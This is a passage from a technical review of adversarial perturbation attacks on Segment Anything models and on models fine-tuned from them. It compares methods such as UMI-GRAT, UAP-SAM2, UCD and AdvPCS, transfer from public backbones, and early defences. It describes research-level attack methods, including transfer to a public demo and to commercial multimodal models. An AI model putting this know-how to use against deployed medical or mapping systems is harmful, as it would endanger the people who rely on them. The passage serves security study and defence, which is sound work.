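| FastSAM (S) | small convolutional network trained on part of SA-1B | 40.06 | 35.14 | 25.74 | 21.42 |
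| FastSAM (X) | larger version of the same network | 67.51 | 60.15 | 55.38 | 37.78 |

HQ-SAM keeps SAM's original weights, so its smallest version contains the surrogate's encoder. Shen and colleagues count this as a black-box test, but the attacker has nearly all of the victim's weights, which explains why this version failed almost completely at budgets of 8 and 16. The two larger versions did better than plain SAM of the same size. At a budget of 8, HQ-SAM (L) still scored 22.60, compared with 4.40 for ViT-L, and HQ-SAM (H) scored 29.50, compared with 9.34 for ViT-H. HQ-SAM also uses features from an early encoder layer, which an attack on SAM's final mask scores may disturb less.

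MobileSAM best resisted perturbations made on ViT-B at budgets of 8 and 16, although its developers trained its encoder to reproduce the output of ViT-H. An encoder can evidently learn to match another's output on ordinary images without inheriting the same weaknesses. This suggests that a developer who distils SAM into a small new encoder avoids some of the risk of copying SAM's weights for fine-tuning. Perturbations made on ViT-H would give a more informative comparison, because that is the encoder MobileSAM imitates.

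The EfficientSAM scores are suspicious because they hardly change when the perturbation budget grows eightfold, while every other model loses at least 14 points between its best and worst score. A model that had not yet failed should lose accuracy as the perturbation grows. Either EfficientSAM had already failed at a budget of 2, which would make it more fragile under transfer than the larger versions of the surrogate, or its masks matched the reference masks poorly for another reason. A test with random noise of the same size would show which explanation is right.

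Larger perturbation budgets also did not always do more damage. MobileSAM performed worst at a budget of 4, and HQ-SAM (L) and HQ-SAM (H) at 8. Shen and colleagues saw the same reversal on plain ViT-H, which scored 9.34 under T-RA at a budget of 8 and 11.43 at 16. They attribute the pattern in HQ-SAM to its similarity to SAM.

All eight victims still segment whatever the user points at, so the test covers neither new tasks nor new kinds of images.

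Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few hand-picked images, with perturbations computed on ViT-B at a budget of 8, to Meta's online demonstration of SAM. Some clicks failed to return the object, but others in the same rectangle still worked, and the service was more robust than the models they ran themselves. They suggest that it may preprocess images or use countermeasures. They could not test enough images on the web page to measure a success rate, so the trial shows only that such an attack can sometimes work on a service whose processing is unknown.

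### From an unrelated segmenter to SAM

*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) attacked SAM from an unrelated surrogate, PSPNet, a convolutional network that assigns each pixel to one of a fixed list of classes. The attack used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes, and ran for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 8. While PSPNet still labels some pixels correctly, the attack weights those pixels differently from the rest. Once PSPNet labels every pixel wrongly, the attack gives more weight to pixels whose predicted class probabilities have moved furthest from the original ones, on the theory that these errors transfer best.

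They write that this method significantly improves transfer to SAM compared with MI-FGSM and two related attacks, but they present the result only as a bar chart. They also don't explain in the main text how they prompted SAM or matched its unlabeled masks to PASCAL VOC classes. Their results on other target models suggest that the improvement depends on the architecture. Adding their method to MI-FGSM lowered the mean IoU of a larger PSPNet from 29.71 to 26.42, but lowered that of two transformer-based segmenters by only about one point each.

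The attack requires the correct labels and a surrogate trained for the victim's task, and an attacker on a private SAM-based model usually has neither. In the other direction, from SAM to the unrelated segmenter SEEM, Croce and Hein had found little transfer, as had Lu and colleagues.

### SAM 2: a new encoder and a memory

SAM 2 segments objects in videos as well as single images. The user marks an object, usually in the first frame, and the model follows it through the rest of the video. For each new frame, SAM 2 combines the frame's features, the user's original prompt and a memory bank with features from earlier frames. It also has a new image encoder that keeps none of SAM's weights, so an attack crafted on SAM cannot rely on shared encoder weights to transfer.

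*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing attacks on SAM and SAM 2 with a budget of 10. DarkSAM, a universal attack by some of the same researchers, reduced SAM's score on two video datasets, YouTube and MOSE, by 98.25% of its clean value, but reduced SAM 2's by only 22.26%. The paper attributes the difference to SAM 2's stored prompt, which keeps pointing the model to the right object, and its memory of earlier frames, which makes up for damage to the current one.

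Some of their experiments support the role of memory. When they perturbed one frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still segmented that frame well. When they perturbed the earlier frames whose features fill the memory bank, the mask in the current frame became noticeably worse. They also computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and added it to all later frames, which did little damage even with a budget of 32.

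However, the comparison with other attacks suggests that memory is not the main protection. Zhou and colleagues adapted each attack to produce one universal perturbation and ran it on SAM 2 itself. They tested the result on videos and on single frames, where memory plays no part. The table gives the mean IoU of the smallest SAM 2 with click prompts, averaged over the YouTube, MOSE and DAVIS datasets. On clean images and videos, SAM 2's average is above 76.

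| Attack, computed on SAM 2 | Videos | Single frames |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| S-RA | 59.2 | 56.3 |
| DarkSAM | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| UAD | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| UAPGD (a universal form of PGD) | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.7 | 42.0 |

SAM 2's resistance to these attacks is more likely due to its encoder or training than to its memory, a possibility Zhou and colleagues mention. If memory were the reason, the attacks should do much more damage to single frames than to videos. Attack-SAM and S-RA do only two to three points more, and the others do less.

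In the headline comparison, "transfer" probably means that the DarkSAM method was run again on SAM 2, not that a perturbation was carried over from SAM. On YouTube and MOSE, the DarkSAM perturbation computed on SAM 2 left an average score of 59.7, about a fifth below SAM 2's usual clean score and close to the reported drop of 22.26%. A perturbation from SAM would presumably lower the score even less, because it is not fitted to SAM 2's encoder.

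The paper's own attack, UAP-SAM2, has a loss with three parts. One makes SAM 2 mistake the object for background, and another moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame. The third maximizes the difference between the features of consecutive perturbed frames, so that the memory bank fills with content that doesn't match the current frame. To avoid depending on one prompt, the attack divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. UAP-SAM2 is clearly the strongest attack in the table, but it still leaves SAM 2 with about half of its accuracy, whereas DarkSAM reduced the original SAM's score to below 1 under clicks on photographs.

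Zhou and colleagues tested three released models (two sizes of SAM 2 and one size of the updated SAM 2.1) and Sam2Long, which improves memory for long videos without further training. They did not test a model fine-tuned from SAM 2.

### SAM 3: a detector for concepts

A user of SAM 3 can type a noun phrase such as "yellow bus", and the model looks for every matching object. This adds a decision that SAM never had to make, namely whether the concept is in the image at all. SAM 3 proposes a set of candidate objects and gives each a final score:

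$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

Here ℓ_i is the raw score of candidate i, p is a single score for the presence of the concept in the image, and σ turns each into a probability. Suppose SAM 3 finds two buses with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, and the presence probability is 0.9. The final scores are 0.86 and 0.72, so both buses pass a threshold of 0.5. If a perturbation lowers only the presence probability to 0.5, the scores fall to 0.48 and 0.40, and SAM 3 leaves both buses out of its output, although their masks may still be perfect.

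An attack on SAM's mask scores for a click does not target this decision. When Wang and colleagues ran older attacks on SAM 3 with a budget of 8, DarkSAM left its average precision at 59.52, S-RA at 58.46 and UAP-SAM2 at 56.82, all within three points of the clean score. The older attacks all used the new attack's training images and optimisation schedule, which may not suit methods designed for other models. The strongest of them by far was the gradient-robust loss of Xia and colleagues, which attacks the encoder. Attacking the encoder was therefore still useful on SAM 3, although the attacker had to compute a new perturbation with SAM 3's own weights.

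Wang and colleagues developed Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), an attack that shifts the encoder's features and adds losses on SAM 3's output. These losses lower the ten highest final scores, shrink the best masks and reduce their overlap with the masks on the clean image. They learned the perturbation from only 100 images, with up to four noun phrases for each. It lowered average precision to 18.73, three points below what the gradient-robust loss achieved. A smaller budget of 4 left average precision at 56.73, so the attack needs most of its full budget.

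The presence score was a weak target on its own. When Wang and colleagues aimed the score loss only at presence, average precision stayed at 57.34. It was 37.45 when they aimed the loss only at the candidates' own scores and 18.73 when they aimed it at the product of the two. In the bus example, it is easier for an attack to lower 0.95 and 0.9 together than to push 0.9 alone down to almost half.

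The UCD perturbation also worked on SAM 3.1, a later release, without being recomputed. Average precision fell from 45.75 to 13.66, a loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM 3. The perturbation lost no strength on the later model, which suggests that the two encoders are very similar, although Wang and colleagues do not compare their weights. They describe the result as black-box transfer, but it resembles an attack from SAM to HQ-SAM (B) more than one from SAM to SAM 2.

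They also added the perturbation to the start of 15-frame videos and measured SAM 3's accuracy on the clean frames that followed. Average precision fell by 4.0 points on the remaining 14 frames when only the first was perturbed, and by 10.4 points on the last frame when the first 14 were perturbed. SAM 3 inherited its memory design from SAM 2, so these results fit the finding that memory limits the effect of a brief disturbance but carries a lasting one into later frames.

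To test a defence, Wang and colleagues retrained SAM 3's output layers with its image encoder frozen, and found that the original perturbation still worked. This is their closest test to an attack on a fine-tuned model, but the retrained model does the same task as the original.

### AdvPCS: one perturbation for text, clicks and boxes

SAM 3 still accepts clicks and boxes, so an attack on text prompts alone may fail when the user clicks on the object or draws a box around it. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou and colleagues present AdvPCS, which searches for one perturbation that works against text, clicks and boxes. For each training image, they look for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. A language model rewrites the noun phrase in several ways, and they keep the version to which SAM 3 responds most strongly. They also compare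 clicks on the left, centre and right of the object, and compare the exact box with ones enlarged by 15% and 30%.

The loss then pushes the presence score and the candidates' scores towards a low target value under all three prompts, with extra weight on boxes, which were the hardest to attack. It also penalises differences between the probabilities under the three prompts, so that the perturbation cannot succeed by fitting just one of them.

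For videos, another part of the loss compares how the memory changes from one frame to the next in the clean and perturbed videos. If two memory features change by (3, 1) in the clean video and by (6, 2) in the perturbed one, the changes point in the same direction and their cosine similarity is 1. The attacker tries to make the perturbed change point in a different direction, such as (−1, 3), which lowers the similarity to 0. The error can then build up over the video.

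Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations only on SA-CO, a dataset released with SAM 3. The table gives the mean IoU on videos before and after the attack for SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and an efficient variant of SAM 3.

| Prompt | Dataset | SAM 3 | SAM 3.1 | Efficient variant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SA-CO | 68.5 → 0.0 | 68.7 → 1.3 | 73.5 → 12.5 | 70.2 → 4.6 |
| Click | YouTube | 85.3 → 6.3 | 85.5 → 17.6 | 56.6 → 28.6 | 75.8 → 17.5 |
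| Click | MOSE | 69.1 → 8.2 | 76.8 → 23.7 | 42.8 → 15.4 | 62.9 → 15.8 |
| Click | DAVIS | 69.7 → 7.9 | 81.6 → 39.1 | 51.6 → 30.7 | 67.6 → 25.9 |
| Box | YouTube | 88.3 → 39.6 | 87.9 → 52.9 | 57.5 → 19.3 | 77.9 → 37.3 |
| Box | MOSE | 75.2 → 25.2 | 82.7 → 43.2 | 39.7 → 13.4 | 65.9 → 27.3 |
| Box | DAVIS | 88.1 → 41.1 | 88.9 → 61.1 | 53.9 → 23.8 | 77.0 → 42.0 |

The abstract highlights the text result, an average below 5%, which is the most favourable one for the attack. It comes from the dataset on which Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbation, while the other rows come from new datasets. The gap between text and the other prompts therefore reflects both the kind of prompt and the change of dataset. The box and click results come from the same three datasets, and there the models keep, on average, about twice as much accuracy with boxes as with clicks. A box tells the model where the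 object is and how large it is, so the result depends less on the detector that the attack targets.

Zhou and colleagues report transfer between models in a separate figure, so the scores in the table probably come from a perturbation computed on each model with full access to it. If so, they measure how vulnerable each release is to an attacker who has its weights, not how well an attack on one release transfers to another. On single images, the efficient variant's score fell far less than those of the two full models. With box prompts on YouTube frames, it fell from 71.0 to 59.4, while SAM 3's fell from 88.2 to 4.2.

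The main AdvPCS results, like those of UAP-SAM2 and UCD, cover general-purpose models, not models adapted to a new task. SAM2-Adapter, which applies the adapter method to SAM 2 for camouflage, shadows and medical images, would be a suitable victim for testing transfer to adapted models. The attacker would have to compute the perturbation on SAM 2, because SAM 2 shares no weights with the original SAM.

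## What the public encoder gives the attacker, compared with shared ImageNet backbones

Developers were adapting public models in large numbers before SAM, building specialised classifiers on backbones, which are networks already trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Attacks on these classifiers date back to at least 2018. The benefit of SAM to an attacker therefore depends on what attackers could already do.

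### The definition and its assumptions

Xia and colleagues start by describing how the two models come about. SAM's weights φ_s minimise a loss on its own training data D. The victim's weights φ_τ minimise another loss on a private dataset D_τ, and their training starts from φ_s:

$$\phi_s=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\phi(x),y)\right],\qquad \phi_\tau=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}_\tau(f_\phi(x),y)\right],\qquad \phi_\tau\leftarrow\phi_s$$

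The attack depends on the fine-tuned weights staying fairly close to SAM's. If fine-tuning always reached a single best set of weights for the task, the starting point would make no difference, and an attacker would learn nothing about the victim from SAM's weights.

Their Definition 1 then asks for a perturbation δ_s that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta_s\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_\tau\left(f_{\phi_\tau}(x_\tau),\,f_{\phi_\tau}(x_\tau+\delta_s)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_s=\mathcal{AT}(f_{\phi_s},x_\tau),\quad D_\tau\ \text{private}$$

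Here AT is the attack procedure, for example UMI-GRAT, and its only inputs are SAM and the clean image x_τ. Taken literally, the formula leaves nothing to maximise, because the chosen procedure determines δ_s. The attacker can only choose between procedures, so Xia and colleagues define the best procedure as the one that does the most damage on average over D_τ. An attacker cannot compute this average, but researchers who have the victim model and its data can use it to compare attacks.

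Several further conditions must hold for the attack to work outside the laboratory. The table shows which of them the published experiments on SAM have tested.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The victim descends from SAM | All the fine-tuned victims do. Perturbations from SAM did little to SEEM, a segmenter outside the SAM family. |
| The attacker knows the victim's size of SAM | Xia and colleagues tested mismatched sizes only on SAM itself, not on fine-tuned models. |
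| Fine-tuning leaves the encoder similar enough | Tested on models with LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. |
| The attacker has the exact clean image | All tests of UMI-GRAT and VeSCA give the attacker this image. |
| The perturbation reaches the model intact | Xia and colleagues did not test resizing or other preprocessing. |

The last condition could matter a great deal in practice. A program might halve the width and height of an image by averaging each block of 2 × 2 pixels. If the attacker changed the four pixels by +10, −10, +10 and −10, the average change is zero and the perturbation disappears. If the changes were +10, +10, +10 and −10, half of the perturbation survives. An attacker can include the resizing method in the gradient computation, but must first find out what it is. The only trial described so far on a service with unknown processing is the one in which Shen and colleagues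 uploaded a few images to Meta's online demonstration, and the attack worked only for some clicks.

Needing the exact image also restricts the attacker. To alter a CT slice, the attacker must obtain it after the scan, compute the perturbation and put the altered slice back before the segmenter runs. A universal perturbation would avoid the need to obtain the slice beforehand and compute a perturbation for it. UMI-GRAT starts from a universal perturbation, but Xia and colleagues report the damage to fine-tuned models only after ten further steps on each image.

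### From teacher to student

In the older form of transfer learning, a developer copies the first layers of a public "teacher" network into a "student" and adds a few new layers for the task. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) describes an early attack on such students, which a team led by Wang published in 2018. The attacker changes an image until its features inside the network resemble those of a chosen target image. If the copied layers produce the same features for both images, the later layers compute the same output for both, so the student gives the altered image the target's label. The attacker needs no knowledge of the new layers.

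*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes three studies that developed strong attacks of this kind. All three gave the attacker full access to the teacher but not to the student's weights. According to the review, the attacks depend on the attacker knowing the teacher and on the student's feature extractor not differing much from it. Rezaei and Liu's *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) also exploits transfer learning.

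Xia and colleagues call their study the first to use only SAM to attack models fine-tuned from it. The general idea of attacking a private model through the public model it was built from was already six years old, but they do not cite the 2018 attack. They do cite two later attacks on public encoders by Zhou, Hu and colleagues, who also worked on DarkSAM. One of these is *Downstream-Agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023).

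That attack and Ban and Dong's *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) aim to harm any model built on a public encoder, whatever its task. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, point out that such attacks only try to change the prediction, without controlling what it changes to. They also usually add the same perturbation to every image. Lei and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that produces a separate perturbation G(x) for each image x. They trained it to minimise

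$$2\,\lVert E(x+G(x))-E(x_t)\rVert_2+\lVert G(x)\rVert_2$$

where E is the public encoder and x_t is a "threat image" that the attacker picks. The first term pulls the features towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the perturbation small.

The tests used small ResNet18 encoders (a standard convolutional network) that ten methods had trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of images in ten classes. When the attacker and the victim both used CIFAR10, nearly every altered image got the same label as the threat image. When the victim instead classified animals from a different dataset, an average of 61% of altered images matched the threat image's label. The attack beat both earlier methods on all six encoders used to compare them.

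Lei and colleagues also let the victim fine-tune the encoder. The success rate stayed between 84% and 100% for the six encoders they tested, which they attribute to fine-tuning barely changing the weights. The attack also worked on encoders that shared no weights with the surrogate, though all the encoders had the same architecture and training data. Average success rates on these other encoders were between 56% and 81%, depending on the surrogate, but the rate for one pair was only 4%. The perturbations must have been fairly large, because the images became visibly different when Lei and colleagues removed the second term of the loss. The results are therefore not comparable with attacks that use a budget of 10.

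### Adversarial Neuron Manipulation

The closest parallel to SAM-Road comes from work on satellite and aerial images. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that give aerial photographs labels such as "harbour", "forest" and "runway". They built the classifiers from four ImageNet backbones (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG11 and VGG19), retraining only the last layer of the ResNets and the last three layers of the VGG networks.

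Their attack, Adversarial Neuron Manipulation (ANM), picks a neuron in the public backbone and searches for one perturbation that pushes its value far above normal on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For a neuron φ and a target value t, it minimises the average of

$$\left(t-\phi(x+\delta)\right)^2$$

over these photographs x. Bai and colleagues set t to the neuron's mean plus ten standard deviations. One neuron of ResNet50 had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so its target was 2.2. This reduced classification accuracy to 5%, while a target equal to the mean left it at 86%. Much higher targets did less damage than 2.2.

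A stronger version raises the activations of 12 neurons at once, starting with one and repeatedly adding the neuron that shares the most information with those already chosen. Both versions produce a perturbation that works on any image, so unlike with UMI-GRAT, the attacker doesn't need the victim's image in advance. The perturbation budget is 16, larger than the 10 common in attacks on fine-tuned SAM models.

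Bai and colleagues tested ten perturbations for each backbone on two datasets, UCM with 21 classes and AID with 30. The classifiers were 85% to 94% accurate on clean images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the 12-neuron attack removed. The columns for other backbones average over five classifiers, including two built on EfficientNet and MobileNet.

| Surrogate | Same backbone, UCM | Other backbones, UCM | Same backbone, AID | Other backbones, AID |
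|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 81.8 | 43.6 | 84.2 | 59.4 |
| ResNet50 | 80.1 | 41.4 | 83.6 | 57.5 |
| VGG11 | 62.5 | 33.4 | 73.7 | 46.5 |
| VGG19 | 74.5 | 39.2 | 78.5 | 52.7 |

These are averages of the individual results. Bai and colleagues report averages for other backbones that are five to ten points higher than the averages of their individual results. A subtraction error in the VGG19 row also raises their UCM average for matching backbones from 74.7 to 76.0.

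A shared backbone adds about 35 points of damage on UCM and 26 on AID, but more than half of the damage remains when the victim uses a different backbone. Bai and colleagues describe these victims as having no similarity to the surrogate in architecture or training. This is an overstatement, since the ResNet and VGG backbones were all trained on ImageNet, and ResNet18 and ResNet50 belong to the same family. Their tables also lack a useful comparison, the accuracy lost to random noise of the same size.

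### SAM and ImageNet backbones, point by point

None of these studies attacks both a model built on SAM and a model built on an ImageNet backbone for the same task, and their damage figures are not directly comparable. Bai and colleagues measured image classification accuracy under a universal perturbation with a budget of 16, whereas Xia and colleagues measured mask quality under per-image perturbations with a budget of 10. The table therefore separates what the studies measured or documented from inferences.

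| Point | ImageNet backbones | SAM | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that stay fixed | all but the last one to three layers | from all of SAM to none | documented |
| Source and target tasks | labels for photographs, labels for aerial images | outlines in photographs, organs, roads, shadows | documented, effect inferred |
| Transfer between models that share no weights | more than half of the damage on average | strong between some sizes, weak to SEEM | measured separately |
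| Number of public alternatives | several families with several sizes each | three sizes | documented, market shares unknown |
| Recognising the victim's origin | the attacker must find the right backbone | developers often use "SAM" in the name | inferred |
| Cost of a surrogate for the task | low for a classifier | low if labelled images are available | inferred |

**Fixed weights** favour the attacker of an ImageNet-based classifier, because the ResNet victims have exactly the surrogate's features up to their last layer. SAMed and SAM-Adapter keep Meta's weights but add new ones throughout the encoder, and SAM-Road changes all of Meta's weights. Severe damage evidently doesn't require fixed weights, since UMI-GRAT practically destroyed SAMed's performance and MI-FGSM halved SAM-Road's recall, even though one would expect perturbations to transfer less well to these models.

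In theory, though, attacks should transfer less well from SAM than from an ImageNet backbone, because SAM's task differs more from those of the models fine-tuned from it. An ImageNet classifier and an aerial classifier both assign one label to an image, while SAM outlines whatever the user points at and SAMed labels eight organs without a prompt. Task similarity seemed to explain why the camouflage detector failed under every attack and the shadow detector resisted most of them. But the SAM and ImageNet studies use different measures and budgets, so they cannot show whether the greater difference between tasks protects models fine-tuned from SAM more than those fine-tuned from ImageNet backbones.

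The number of public models matters because an attacker may guess the wrong one. Bai and colleagues list VGG, ResNet, U-Net, EfficientNet and MobileNet as common starting points in remote sensing. If an attacker knows only that the victim uses some ImageNet backbone, a wrong guess reduces the damage by about a third to a half. SAM comes in three sizes, and a perturbation from ViT-B also did serious damage to the two larger ones, which suggests that a wrong guess matters less with SAM. Establishing whether more deployed models are derived from SAM than from ResNet would require a count of models in use.

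The attacker needs some idea of which model the victim was fine-tuned from. Researchers have treated identifying that model as an attack in itself, for example in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021). Published descendants of SAM rarely hide their origin, and SAMed, MedSAM, SAM-Adapter and SAM-Road all have SAM in their names. A company that sells a segmentation service has no reason to be as open, and an attacker who studies the service's outputs to identify the original model is no longer working without access to the victim.

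Xia and colleagues argue that as foundation models grow, training a surrogate for the victim's task takes many more resources. Earlier surrogates took few. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google in which the attacker trained a substitute on labels obtained from the victim. With only 800 queries, the resulting images fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%. Xia and colleagues' definition rules out this method because the attacker may not query the victim.

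The argument about size is less convincing for models that use LoRA. SAMed adds about 147,000 trainable parameters to the encoder, and Zhang and Liu trained it on 18 CT scans. An attacker with a few public scans of the same organs could follow their recipe and obtain a surrogate that shares both SAM's weights and the victim's task. The main obstacle is thus getting labelled data, which may be impossible for a rare disease or a secret product. Xia and colleagues did not compare their attack with one that uses such a surrogate, so it is hard to tell how much SAM's weights alone help an attacker who knows nothing about the task.

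A proper comparison would need two models for the same task and images, one built on SAM and one on an ImageNet backbone, with the attacker using the public model each was built on. Hetang and colleagues trained such a pair for road mapping, both with ViT-B encoders. But the version that started from ImageNet did so badly on clean images that an attack could not make it much worse. Camouflage detection or CT organ segmentation might allow a fairer test, provided that both versions perform well before the attack.

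### The same attack on video models

Neither the definition nor the feature distance depends on segmentation. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same definition to public models that turn videos into features. Three of the researchers also worked on UMI-GRAT, so this is an extension by partly the same team, not independent confirmation.

They treat fine-tuned and frozen encoders separately. For a fine-tuned encoder, they use the same formula as Proposition 1. For a frozen encoder with a new output network, or head, the difference between the victim's gradient and the surrogate's becomes

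$$\Delta\delta_\tau-\Delta\delta_s=\nabla L\cdot\nabla h^{g}\cdot\nabla f_\phi$$

where f_φ is the encoder and h^g is the change in the head. The attacker can compute the encoder's gradient ∇f_φ exactly, so the only unknown is the head. This is the situation of the ImageNet classifiers, while models such as SAMed have unknown changes in every layer.

Their main test is temporal action detection, finding when each action in a long video starts and ends. The attacker used the public encoder VideoMAE with a budget of 8 and four steps. Three of the four victim models use frozen VideoMAE features, and the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes the encoder. The table gives the mean average precision on THUMOS14, a standard dataset. TVA, the attack that Lu, Yu and colleagues propose, adds two losses to the feature distance. One compares clean and perturbed frames across the whole batch, and the other makes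 the features of consecutive frames inconsistent.

| Victim | Encoder | No attack | MI-FGSM | TVA with MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | frozen | 50.40 | 6.73 | 0.12 |
| TriDet | frozen | 49.85 | 6.77 | 0.44 |
| DyFaDet | frozen | 49.85 | 7.02 | 0.29 |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.17 | 19.18 | 4.07 |

These results resemble those on SAM. A simple attack on the encoder does great damage, a more elaborate one does more, and the fine-tuned model holds up better than the frozen ones. MI-FGSM left AdaTAD, the fine-tuned model, with about a third of its precision and the other three with about a seventh. Fine-tuning may not be the only reason, because AdaTAD also differs from the others in processing raw frames end to end.

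The ranking of attacks can change between datasets. BSR was the strongest alternative to UMI-GRAT on CT scans, but on the THUMOS14 videos it barely lowered average precision, leaving it at 49.0, one or two points below the clean score.

### Brain recordings: a controlled test of fine-tuning

Studies of SAM have not varied the adaptation method while keeping the attack and the data fixed. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) did so for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They built private models from public EEG encoders to recognise imagined movements, emotions or epileptic seizures. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on a frozen encoder in one version and fine-tuned the whole model in the other.

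Their attacker knows more than that of Xia and colleagues, because it has 20 labelled recordings of each class and the correct label of the recording to be altered, as well as the public encoder. The attack, SW-ProxyCE, first rescales the encoder's features so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot count for less. It then averages the features over the 20 recordings of each class to get a typical example, or prototype. A single FGSM step makes the recording less similar to its own class prototype and more similar to the others.

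Cong and colleagues compared this with an existing attack that only shifts the encoder's features, similar to the approach used on SAM. The table gives the average loss in balanced accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their results. The first two rows cover three general encoders on all three tasks. The last two cover MIRepNet, an encoder trained specifically for imagined movements, on that task.

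| Public encoder | Adaptation | Feature shift only | SW-ProxyCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General encoders | frozen | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| General encoders | fully fine-tuned | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| MIRepNet | frozen | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| MIRepNet | fully fine-tuned | 32.2 | 54.3 |

For the general encoders, full fine-tuning cut the damage from SW-ProxyCE by more than half. This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning itself weakens transfer, because the encoders, tasks and attack are the same in both rows. It agrees with the explanation that Xia and colleagues give for SAM, although EEG recordings have little in common with images. Lei and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly weakened their attack, but their victim models classified photographs similar to the encoder's training images.

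The MIRepNet results suggest that how similar the tasks are matters at least as much. On imagined movements, the feature shift lowered the accuracy of the general encoders by only 5.3 points on average, but it lowered that of the models built on MIRepNet by 27.3. The fully fine-tuned version lost even more than the frozen one, mainly because it had been more accurate before the attack, and both ended up near 10% under SW-ProxyCE. An encoder that already does nearly the right task needs little retraining, so the victim stays close to the public version. The same is true of the camouflage detector built on SAM. But MIRepNet also uses its own filtering and alignment of the recordings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

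The EEG results also qualify the claim that a public encoder is enough for an attacker. Shifting the features did little harm to models fine-tuned from the general encoders, and the attack became dangerous only with labelled examples. Part of the difference from the SAM results may come from the optimisation, since SW-ProxyCE takes one step and the attacks on SAM usually take ten. Knowledge of the task might also help against models fine-tuned from SAM, especially the shadow detector, which withstood most encoder attacks. The labelled examples do not have to come from the victim's data. When Cong and colleagues took them from one person in a different EEG dataset, the attack still lowered the victims' scores by 16.7 points on average.

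### How far the "single-point risk" goes

Qin and colleagues describe SAM's weaknesses as a "single-point risk" that could make many applications fail. With one public file, an attacker can attack organ segmenters, road mappers and camouflage detectors without training a surrogate or collecting labels for any of them, and UMI-GRAT takes less than half a second per image. Attackers of ImageNet-based models have a similar advantage, but they have to choose among more backbones.

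The phrase "single point of failure" overstates the damage, because it implies that everything connected to the encoder would fail. Under UMI-GRAT or VeSCA, the shadow detector was still right about 87% of the time, counting shadow and lit areas equally. The most damaging combination, UMI-GRAT with PGN, lowered this to about 66%, while a useless detector would score 50%. Grounded SAM uses SAM unmodified, yet it kept more than half of its average precision under both UMI-GRAT and VeSCA. MobileSAM, which was trained to imitate SAM's encoder, was less affected by perturbations from ViT-B than the larger versions of SAM were.

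Failures also need not happen together, because an attacker who wants to harm ten hospitals has to alter the images in ten separate systems. UMI-GRAT and VeSCA compute a new perturbation for each image, and no experiment described here adds the same perturbation to the inputs of several SAM-based models for different tasks. The universal perturbations of Bai and colleagues come closer to a common cause of failure, because each damaged classifiers on two datasets and several backbones. An attacker would still have to add them to the input of every system.

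The risk has to be weighed against the release's benefits to developers. SAM-Road did far better with SAM's weights than without them, and SAMed needed only a few scans to come close to the best specialised networks. A developer who gives up SAM for safety will probably choose another public backbone, and the results for aerial classifiers show that these carry the same kind of risk. Separately trained networks are safer from transferred attacks, as the tests on volumetric CT segmenters suggested, but they need enough data to reach useful accuracy.

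Keeping an encoder private would not fully remove the risk. Lu, Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on a public image encoder, SigLIP, with a budget of 16, and tested them on two commercial models whose weights are secret. The perturbations changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions in videos and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Some of these answers might have changed under random noise too, so the rates are upper limits on the attack's own effect. SAM's encoder can no longer be made private, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

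The public weights also help the people who run the fine-tuned models. Before deploying its segmenter, a hospital can use SAM to compute the same perturbations as an attacker and, unlike the attacker, measure how much they degrade the segmenter's output.

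## Defences for those who fine-tune SAM

A hospital can try to protect its fine-tuned model against perturbations computed on SAM by starting from a hardened version of SAM, training its own model differently, or cleaning up images before the model receives them. Researchers designed most of these defences for other attacks. A convincing defence for a model like SAMed should protect the fine-tuned model against encoder-only perturbations from SAM, even when the attacker knows about the defence and adapts. Adaptation matters because many early defences only hid the model's gradients, and adaptive attacks easily got around them, as Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) recall in *Defense That Attacks*. An attacker without access to the private model can still adapt by applying the published recipe to SAM and using the result as the surrogate.

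### Hardened versions of SAM

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images together with the correct answers. Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) used an unusual form of it in *ASAM*. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn 1% of the photographs in SA-1B into realistic variants that are hard for SAM and still match the original masks, instead of adding near-invisible perturbations. They then tuned SAM on these variants, updating only the learned vectors from which the decoder produces its masks. These vectors make up about 0.001% of SAM, or roughly a thousand numbers in a model the size of ViT-B.

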